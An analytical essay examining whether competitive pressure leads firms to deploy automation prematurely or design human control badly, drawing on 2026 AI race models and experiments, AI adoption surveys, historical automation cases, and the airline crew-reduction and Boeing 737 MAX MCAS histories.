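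*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this kind of restraint when two firms can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan), and permanent racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one numerical example from this middle range, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down itself, and 0.3448 if it races at once.

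The low-risk result is the most relevant to ordinary automation. The model covers only risk to the firms' own profits, and a confusing display can kill passengers without coming close to ending an industry. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also bore some of society's losses, which corresponds to a higher *s* in the worked example.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. In the middle range, a firm that can develop its technology unseen for long enough will build up a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that secrecy makes restraint easier, because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. A team that knows its rival's capability can then use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that sell and update products over many years can react to each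 other, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic for them.

Openness still doesn't guarantee restraint. An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers firms that can stop developing but cannot start again. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. The paper quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of how a company would act. In the model, firms that distrust each other enough race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped can make things worse for a time, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

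### What people do in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people paired online as competing companies. In each round, a player could develop a technology safely and move one step, or develop it unsafely, move one and a half steps and receive a higher immediate payment. A race lasted at least five rounds. The player who got furthest won a prize of 100, while a single round paid at most 2.4. Winners could then lose everything, and the probability of this rose with their proportion of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

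Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general taste for gambling would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. Looking for other patterns afterwards, they found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just made one. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely when both players had just chosen the safe option, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

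The rules made some risk-taking very attractive. Against a rival who always played safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds would win the whole prize, with at most a 10% chance of losing everything. Unsafe choices also didn't harm outsiders. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much competition added to risk-taking. Anderson and colleagues compared people with and without rivals, but gave them no safety choice. A better test would vary the competition and let rushing hurt a third party.

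In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same race in groups of two to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. These results are weak evidence of how firms behave.

### Why a firm might take care anyway

Waiting can be the more profitable strategy. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, replied to the pre-emption theory with a model in which a product improves the longer a firm develops it. One firm launches a basic version and has the market to itself for a while. The other launches a better version later and earns more in total. This happens only if buyers differ enough in how much they will pay for quality. Firms rush to launch first if the first firm can lock customers in, if imitation is slow, or if buyers all want much the same thing.

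For waiting to benefit a firm, buyers also have to be able to recognise the better quality. Airlines find displays hard to judge, so a manufacturer that delays release to improve one may gain nothing. Even when the patient firm eventually wins, the first customers have to work with the poorer product until then.

In Dutta and colleagues' model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not any firm has launched. In practice, a later firm can also learn from the pioneer's mistakes, which makes waiting more attractive. How much it learns depends on what becomes public. An accident report that identifies a confusing display helps every manufacturer, but a company can keep its records of near misses private.

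Liability raises *s* directly, since a firm that has to compensate victims bears more of the harm. It works less well when courts blame the operator for failing to step in, and it is limited by what the firm is worth. Suppose the expected harm of 30 comes from a 3% chance of an accident costing 1,000, and the firm is worth 200. The firm can lose at most 200, so its expected loss is at most 6 and *s* is at most 0.2, however strict the law is. With the original numbers, that firm would rush, though a larger company with more to lose might not.

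Reputation and repeat purchases can make a rushed launch expensive later. At *s* = 0.5, a firm that rushes alone gains an extra 10 straight away, so rushing is a mistake if disappointed customers later take away business worth more than that. But customers must first notice the problem, which they may not do if failures are rare. They must also be free to leave, and the lock-in that rewards the early firm makes this harder, because they have already trained their staff on its product.

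### What to measure

In theory, competing firms may be careful, caught in a prisoner's dilemma, or willing to rush while others bear the harm. To tell which case fits a real industry, researchers would need to estimate the quantities in the worked example. These include how many customers an early firm takes from its rivals, how long it keeps them, and how much firms pay after accidents, including lost orders, compared with the total harm. The cost of careful design is probably easier to find out than how much buyers will pay for it, which requires sales figures for products that differ mainly in how well people can supervise them. Restraint also depends on how soon a firm can detect a rival's shortcuts and respond.

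*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, harm that falls on others rather than the firm, and the contest for the prize. These need different remedies. Making firms pay for more of the harm they cause would address the second, while the contest may call for rules that bind all rivals. An impatient firm might launch early even if it had no competitors and paid for all the damage.

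Statistical studies of competition and safety can help to separate these motives if they compare firms with similar liability and products. The most useful evidence would come from a firm that gains or loses a serious rival while little else changes. Competition is probably responsible if the firm cuts testing and training when the rival appears. If it was already cutting them before it had a serious rival, it more likely did so because somebody else was paying for the harm.

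## How fast is automation adopted, and does competition set the pace?

Businesses have often taken decades to adopt machines that already worked, usually because much else had to change before the machines were worth having. By contrast, models of firms racing to deploy automation predict that it will reach people too early.

### Three slow technologies

Inventors had devised automatic telephone switching by the end of the 1880s. AT&T, the largest US firm for most of the twentieth century, began replacing its operators only in the late 1910s and finished in the 1970s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why this took so long when the company had plenty of capital and made its own equipment. They found that nearly every other activity in the business depended on how the operators worked, so AT&T had to adapt the firm and the technology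 to each other before it could start. Automatic exchanges were then profitable only in larger markets, and AT&T automated smaller ones after the equipment improved or their service areas grew.

AT&T had little direct competition by the time it began installing automatic exchanges, so rivalry is a poor explanation for its decision. Smaller independent companies had been installing them since the 1890s. A lack of rivals may have contributed to AT&T's delay, but the independents also had less existing business to rearrange.

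Factories were slow to adopt electric motors for a similar reason. The economic historian Paul David noted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity driving machinery in US factories. They took roughly another 20 years to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts running through a building of several storeys. Swapping the engine for one large motor saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor. That usually meant building a new factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap old ones that still ran. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design factories for electric motors.

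Public trust probably mattered most in the case of lifts. Push-button lifts that needed no attendant were available by about 1900, but attendants were still common in large American buildings in the 1940s. Passengers were nervous about riding without one. Early automatic controls could also answer only one call at a time, which suited a small block of flats but not an office tower. In September 1945 about 15,000 building workers in New York, including lift attendants, went on strike, which disrupted much of the city's office work and gave owners a reason to do without attendants. Controls that could coordinate a whole bank of lifts arrived around 1950, and most attendants disappeared over the next two decades. Better controls and public acceptance came at about the same time, so it's hard to say how much of the delay was due to distrust and how much to the limits of the early controls.

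People remember these technologies partly because they were adopted so slowly, so we can't use them to estimate how long adoption usually takes. They also aren't evidence that slow adopters are careful. AT&T and the factory owners were mostly waiting for automation to become profitable, and nothing in these cases suggests that they used the time to make it easier to supervise.

### How many firms use AI?

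Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share that had at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. A table of the bureau's results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows an increase from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, or about eight percentage points a year. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the average among firms with at least 250 employees was about 41% over the six surveys to October.

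These figures depend heavily on what the survey asks. Until November 2025 the bureau asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services". Growth rates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) imply that just under 10% said yes in September 2025. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the share nearly doubled. In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order. This made little difference, with the next two results at 24.2% and 25.0%.

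Adoption estimates also depend on who is counted. Allen, writing for the Federal Reserve, compared three surveys, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, provides a fourth figure. All four describe the United States between November 2025 and January 2026.

| What the figure measures | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Firms that used AI in any business function | 18% |
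| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work | 41% |
| Workers whose firm had adopted AI, according to its executives | 78% |

Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but only 27% of employment, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment. Large firms use AI more, so any figure that gives them more weight will be higher. Allen thinks this probably explains much of the difference between 18% and 78%. But when the Census Bureau weights its own survey by employment, it gets only 32%, so most of the gap seems to come from something else. The 78% comes from senior executives, who may know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever fills in the Census form, or may feel pressure to report some. Census respondents may also leave out minor uses.

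In the European Union, 20% of businesses with at least ten staff used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports a range from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, and an EU average of 13.5% the year before. In Germany, which has newer figures, the share rose from 26% to 37% in a year, and to 73% among firms with at least 250 employees, according to the national statistics office's *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Two months earlier, Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) had put German adoption at 57%. Bitkom is a digital-industry trade association whose members benefit if companies think that most others already use AI.

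The AI surveys' eight or eleven points a year can't be compared directly with electrification's average of a little over two points a year between 1899 and about 1919, because David measured the share of factory power that came from electric motors. By the standard of the AI surveys, a steam-powered mill with one electric motor would have been an adopter. Deep use of AI is much less common in surveys that measure it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the 2,473 small-business owners polled by Goldman Sachs used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners had volunteered for Goldman Sachs's own business training programme, so they are probably keener on new methods than most.

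A European Commission survey of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms is more relevant to human control. It asked about AI together with algorithmic management, which is software that helps managers to organise staff. RTTNews reported in *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) that 42% of the firms used one or the other, mostly in a limited and experimental way. Only 2% described their decisions as fully automated, though some firms may have been unwilling to tell a pollster that they had removed people from decisions altogether.

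### Does rivalry drive adoption?

Many executives say that competition sets the pace of adoption. In IBM's 2025 study of 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries, 64% agreed that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. But only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology. IBM sells AI systems and AI consulting, so it gains if executives believe that their peers are hurrying. In Germany, Bitkom found that one firm in three saw AI as a threat to its existence.

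Surveys like these show what executives feel, or are willing to say. A chief executive who fears falling behind may be worried about rivals, investors or looking out of date. To show that competition affects how fast firms automate, researchers have to compare firms that face different amounts of it.

The economists Timothy Hannan and John McDowell studied how US banks adopted cash machines in the 1970s. In *The Determinants of Technology Adoption* (1984), they found that banks were more likely to adopt in local markets dominated by a few banks. In *Rival Precedence and the Dynamics of Technology Adoption* (1987), they found that a bank was more likely to adopt once a competitor had done so. These findings can both be true if a bank responds to particular competitors that it can watch, rather than to the number of competitors. But banks in the same town also have similar customers and wages,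 so they might have installed machines at about the same time without reacting to one another.

After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, European countries lifted quotas on some of its goods, which increased competition in those products for reasons unrelated to any one firm's plans. In *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2016), Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen found that firms facing more Chinese competition made more use of information technology. They attributed about 14% of Europe's technology upgrading between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese imports, counting both changes within firms and the shift of jobs towards more advanced firms. Massoud Karshenas and Paul Stoneman's *Rank, Stock, Order, and Epidemic Effects in the Diffusion of New Process Technologies* (1993), however, found little sign that British engineering firms hurried to buy computer-controlled machine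 tools to get ahead of their rivals. The firms' own characteristics and the gradual spread of knowledge explained the timing better.

Competition speeds up adoption in some industries, but it is one of several causes, and it accounts for a modest share where these studies best isolate its effect. None of the studies measured whether firms adopted the machines before their staff could supervise them. Earlier adoption is not necessarily premature, since a bank that installs cash machines a year sooner because of a competitor may still install them later than would have been best for its customers.

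Some of the pressure to adopt AI comes from inside the firm. *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, in MHL News, reports a survey of small-business workers by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and Ipsos. In it, 19% said that employees exploring tools on their own had driven most of the adoption at work, while 11% credited guidance from the organisation. Among German firms that had considered AI but didn't use it, Destatis found that 65% gave a lack of knowledge as a reason, 61% data protection and 60% uncertainty about the law. Some of their competitors presumably use AI, but so far that hasn't been enough to make these firms adopt it.

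### Will AI agents spread any differently?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace at which AI transforms society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. They don't want to protect every such delay, and think researchers should ask how to make trials faster. The essay announces a new research organisation and states its outlook, so it offers little evidence on the speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argued this at greater length in an earlier work, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they say that widespread use lags invention by decades in areas where safety is critical.

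The telephone and electricity cases support them, but AI agents reach users differently. AT&T had to install new equipment in each exchange, and a factory owner had to put up a building. A software company can add an agent to a program its customers already use, and they may find it there after an update. The agent can often work through the same files and screens as the staff, so the customer doesn't have to rebuild anything first. Employees can also start using one without asking permission. The consultant Mark Neely, who largely agrees with Kapoor and colleagues, warns in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026) that change may come "on the vendor's timeline rather than yours", because the tools arrive whether or not a company has prepared for them.

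Companies don't come to depend on an agent just because an update makes it available. Nearly half of the German firms that had considered AI without adopting it said it was incompatible with their existing equipment or software. Among the American small-business workers who used AI, only 6% used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement. Kapoor and colleagues are therefore probably right, at least about the economic effects, that reorganisation will take much longer than the technology.

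A factory owner had to plan a new factory before getting the main benefit of electric motors, or many of their new hazards. A company can have an AI agent acting on its files before anyone has decided who will check it, which is less reassuring for human control. The training, division of duties and checking time that supervision depends on take longer to arrange. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74% of owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it. Small businesses often lack formal policies, so the figure may be less alarming than it looks, but it fits the idea that businesses have started using AI before organising how to manage it.

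### Slow adoption can hide an early release

Economy-wide adoption figures average over millions of firms, most of which don't develop automation. The pressure to launch early falls mainly on the few that sell it. One of them can release a system a year before it has properly tested the displays and warnings, and early customers will get that version even if the typical customer takes another 20 years to buy the system.

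Adoption by a small share of firms can also affect a large share of workers. American firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of all firms but employ more than half of the workers. If they all adopted a system and no other firms did, someone looking only at the share of firms using it would conclude that it had hardly spread.

Slow adoption may give sellers another reason to hurry, because buyers who spend years reorganising around one supplier's product find it harder to switch, which benefits early sellers.

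By waiting, later adopters can learn from other people's accidents and buy an improved model. Waiting protects them less when the supplier keeps changing the software. A building owner who bought a lift in 1960 got a design that people had already used for years, but a company that waits five years to adopt an AI agent can receive a new version a week later, on the same day as everyone else.

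## What happened when airliners were automated?

In the 1980s, US airlines replaced the flight engineer, the third person in the cockpit, with automation, and accident rates did not rise. The flight engineer had run the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems from a panel behind the pilots. Airlines stood to save a salary on every flight, and manufacturers could sell them the automated aircraft. Pilots' unions had warned that passengers would be less safe. The change suggests that commercial pressure to reduce the number of people in charge does not always harm safety.

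### From three crew to two

The dispute reached a crisis over the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, which the FAA approved in August 1980 for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement with the union averted a walkout in March 1981, and that a presidential task force followed. The task force's members were John McLucas, who had run the FAA in the 1970s, Fred Drinkwater of NASA, and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general.

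Four months later, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety grounds would not justify a third. Subject to testing, they concluded the same about the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development.

Smaller jets had flown with two pilots since the mid-1960s and accounted for 42% of US airline passenger departures by 1980, so the task force could compare accident records. It found 230 accidents involving US scheduled passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. It counted 74 as crew-related because official investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

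| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which had a crew of three, accounted for most of it. Other records were mixed. Two-person crews seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often. In 37% of the near misses that three-person crews reported and had spotted in time to act, the third person saw the other aircraft first. But three-person crews also reported more near misses per departure. All these reports were voluntary, so the counts partly reflect how willing crews were to file them.

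McLucas and colleagues concluded that crews of two were "at least as safe". That somewhat overstates their evidence, because 74 accidents are too few to rule out a modest difference. The two-person jets were also smaller and flew shorter routes. These jets had simpler automation than the 757 and 767, so their record couldn't show whether two people could supervise a much more automated cockpit.

The unions wanted two-person and three-person crews to fly complete simulated trips before the FAA approved any new aircraft type. Manufacturers replied that this would cause long and expensive delays. Their own method mostly counted the physical tasks a crew had to perform, and Douglas conceded that it did not measure mental workload. The task force accepted the method as the best available and asked manufacturers to use more simulation in future.

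The new aircraft's record in service was a better test. Billings found that US accident rates did not rise over their first ten years. This makes it unlikely that removing the engineer made flying much less safe, but it doesn't prove that it made flying safer, because ground-warning devices and other improvements also helped. The union, ALPA, eventually accepted the change too. *Aviation's Safeguard*, which it published, describes the two-person crew as rigorously tested and proven. ALPA now opposes reducing the crew to one pilot, which European regulators have declined to allow for now.

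Several things probably helped. Designers simplified the systems the engineer had managed instead of handing the same panel to two busier people. The remaining pilots kept full authority over the aircraft. A regulator had to approve each type, and a union with the power to strike forced a public argument about the evidence. McLucas and colleagues also thought sellers had strong reasons to be careful, since accidents would destroy public confidence and cut sales, and airline executives and their families flew on the same aircraft. But they did not assume these incentives would always be enough. After Congress deregulated US airlines in 1978, the task force urged the FAA to hold established carriers to their standards despite pressure to cut costs "in the face of new competition".

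### Confusion over modes

The new kind of accident that worried Billings often involved autopilot modes. A modern autopilot has separate modes for holding a speed, a rate of climb or a descent path, and it responds differently to the same situation in each.

In 1979 an Aeromexico DC-10 was climbing out of Frankfurt on autopilot, probably in a mode that held its rate of climb. As the air thinned, the engines could not sustain both that rate and a safe speed, and the aircraft slowed until it stalled at 29,800 feet. The crew recovered about 11,000 feet lower and flew on to Miami, where they found parts of the tail missing. Both the DC-10 and the China Airlines 747 that dived over the Pacific in 1985 had a flight engineer, so a third crew member did not reliably prevent this kind of mistake.

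The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, had computers that stopped pilots from exceeding certain limits. That June, during a demonstration at Habsheim in France, an Air France captain flew one very low and slowly over an airfield and applied power too late to clear the trees. Three of the 136 people aboard died. French investigators blamed the crew's flying, but noted that training had emphasised the aircraft's protections and may have made pilots feel safer than they were. One protection, which would have added power automatically, did not work below 100 feet.

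In 1990 an Indian Airlines A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore and killed more than 90 people. According to the early account that Billings used, the aircraft was in a descent mode that kept the engines idling. To leave that mode, both pilots had to switch off their flight directors, which are displays that guide the pilot's steering. Only one did, so the engines kept idling while the aircraft slowed to 25 knots below its proper approach speed. The crew began to recover at 140 feet, too late for the engines to build up thrust.

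An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, and an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali in Colombia entered the letter R into the flight computer, expecting it to select a nearby radio beacon. The computer selected one near Bogotá instead, and the Boeing 757 turned towards mountains. The crash killed 159 people.

These accidents show that an interface can mislead trained professionals, but they are weak evidence about competition. Airbus, a newcomer, used advanced cockpits to win customers from Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. Rivalry may therefore have sped up the technology, but that doesn't mean it made the mode displays worse. The clearest sign of commercial pressure came after the accidents.

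### What the FAA's reviews asked for

After Nagoya, the FAA set up a team to study how crews and automation work together. The team wrote in *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) that the problem was not confined to any one manufacturer, airline or region. As the aviation journalist Learmount reported, the team found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it behaved. Pilots also disagreed about which modes to use in each phase of flight and whether to switch the automation off in unusual situations.

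According to FlightGlobal, the team's main requests were that certification test whether a cockpit design leads pilots into error, that manufacturers make human factors a core part of cockpit design, and that regulators review minimum training standards. In a passage that Learmount quotes, the team also recognised "economic pressures that inhibit making changes" when nobody can tie a change closely to an accident.

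Seventeen years later, a joint group of regulators and industry gave the FAA a second review, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (FAA, 2013), with 29 findings and 18 recommendations. The review again dealt with the complexity of the systems, and it raised concern that pilots were losing knowledge and skills. The group asked for more attention to manual flying and better training in keeping track of modes.

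The requested certification test was also slow to arrive. A US rule on designing cockpit equipment to limit and manage pilot error took effect in July 2013. Boeing had applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, and the FAA generally judges an aircraft by the rules in force when the manufacturer applies.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of the A320 whose new engines would burn up to 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737, which dated from the 1960s. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had long been loyal to Boeing, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and said it would also buy 100 737s if Boeing fitted new engines. Boeing launched the re-engined aircraft, the 737 MAX, the following month.

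The most detailed public account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's staff spent 18 months on it, obtained about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen formal interviews. They concluded that competition with the A320neo put Boeing under great financial pressure, which led to extensive efforts to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line.

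Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to be able to move to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. This was valuable to airlines because simulator training would have meant taking pilots off their normal flights and booking scarce simulators. In 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Keeping retraining short would also preserve an advantage over Airbus, because a 737 airline that switched to the A320neo would have to retrain its pilots.

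The promise gave Boeing a reason to avoid anything that made the MAX seem different from its predecessor. Managers turned down a system that could have detected false airspeed readings, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In 2017, the Indonesian airline Lion Air considered simulator training for its MAX pilots, but Boeing staff talked the airline out of it.

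### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. When the nose was high, the engines' housings produced extra lift that tended to raise it further. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to make the aircraft handle like the older model in those conditions.

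MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor showed too high an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A pilot could stop it with a trim switch on the control column. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

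In the original design, MCAS acted only in sharp, high-speed manoeuvres. It needed a second signal, from instruments measuring the forces on the aircraft, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, test flights revealed a handling problem at low speed, where those forces are weaker. Boeing removed the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for each activation, about half of the stabiliser's nose-down travel. One faulty sensor could now set off a much stronger response. The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS read only one at a time and did not compare them.

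Boeing's engineers accepted this partly because they expected pilots to correct a false activation quickly. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. But in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". In its final form, MCAS could complete a full 2.5-degree movement in about 10 seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) records that Boeing did not give the test result to the FAA, its customers or MAX pilots.

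The pilots largely did not know that MCAS existed. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff noted that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and training, and they planned to describe it outside the company as part of an older trim system. In 2016 Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Prosecutors later charged Forkner with fraud. His defence argued that engineers had not told him about the stronger version of MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

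### Two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what the stabiliser was doing and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to its motor. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

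The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise it amid confusing alarms. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

The FAA told airlines that pilots should cut power to the stabiliser if this happened, and Boeing began work on a software fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, although it estimated internally that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

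On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The crew did cut power to the stabiliser, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

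### How the design compares with Billings's principles

| Billings's principle | What Boeing did |
| --- | --- |
| The pilot must be in command | MCAS acted again after each correction, and pulling back on the column did not stop it, although that had stopped automatic trim on earlier 737s |
| The pilot must be informed | Boeing left MCAS out of the manual and the training |
| The pilot must be able to monitor the automation | Boeing rejected an MCAS indicator light, and an alert that the two sensors disagreed did not work on about four in five aircraft |
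| The automation must be predictable | Pilots had no description of MCAS from which to predict what it would do |
| Each must know the other's intent | MCAS took no account of a pilot repeatedly trimming the other way |

Boeing did respect the principle of involvement. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand, so neither crew was just watching, and the accidents had little to do with complacency or inattention. The pilots also kept some command, because the cutoff switches worked. The Lion Air crew on the second flight had the authority to stop MCAS but lacked the information to see that they should.

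Boeing could have met most of these principles at modest cost. The version of MCAS that returned to service in 2020 compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can pull. Pilots now train for it in a simulator.

### Was competition to blame?

Peter DeFazio, the Democrat who chaired the committee, said that Boeing had acted "under pressure to compete with Airbus and deliver profits for Wall Street". Democratic staff wrote the report to explain failures at Boeing and the FAA. They relied heavily on Boeing's own records, so the report's facts are harder to dismiss than its emphasis. But DeFazio described two pressures, and shareholders would want profits even if Airbus did not exist.

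Some critics put more weight on the airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and investigators rejected the photographs its mechanic supplied as proof of the sensor repair because they showed a different aircraft. The FAA revoked the certificate of the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor, after finding that the company lacked proper records. The Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator, and the first officer had only 207 hours on the 737. US and French investigators thought Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, gave too little attention to the crew's performance.

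These failings help explain why particular flights crashed, but they do not explain well why two such similar crashes happened within five months at different airlines. The two captains and the Lion Air first officer had each flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours. Older 737s used similar sensors, and a faulty one could cause confusing warnings, but those aircraft had no MCAS to push the nose down.

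Other explanations lie within Boeing and the FAA. Critics say that Boeing put finance ahead of engineering after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. The FAA also let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and the committee's staff documented several cases in which those employees failed to alert the agency to possible problems. Weak oversight makes it easier for a manufacturer to hide things, though it doesn't give it a motive to do so. A company with a stronger safety culture or a stricter regulator might have built a safer aircraft while facing the same rival.

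Airbus is a partial test of this, since it was in the same contest and re-engined the A320 without a comparable disaster. But Airbus was in an easier position. The A320 was two decades newer and stood higher off the ground, which left more room for large engines, and its flight computers already used three angle-of-attack sensors. Airbus had also moved first, while Boeing was trying to catch up and keep its customers. The comparison therefore shows that rivalry alone wasn't enough to cause such a disaster, but not what Boeing would have done without a rival.

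The evidence that competition influenced Boeing is strongest for its decision to re-engine the 737, made within weeks of the American Airlines order. The evidence is fairly strong for the goal of avoiding simulator training, since Boeing put a price on it in a contract. But a monopolist would also have had some reason to pursue that goal, because airlines pay more for an aircraft that is cheaper to introduce. The evidence is weakest for the single sensor. Nobody has produced a document showing that Boeing chose it to beat Airbus, and a mistaken belief about how fast pilots react could explain the choice.

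Haste doesn't seem to have been the main problem either. Boeing had enough time to act on the test pilot's slow response, which came more than four years before the MAX entered service. An extra year would have helped only if Boeing had been willing to tell pilots and regulators about MCAS, and its training goal gave it a reason not to. The case is better evidence that competition can make a firm design human control badly than that it makes a firm launch too soon.

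### What it cost Boeing

In January 2020, with the fleet still grounded, Boeing estimated the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion, including compensation to airlines. Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing in every year from 2019 to 2025, although production problems unrelated to MCAS also slowed Boeing's deliveries.

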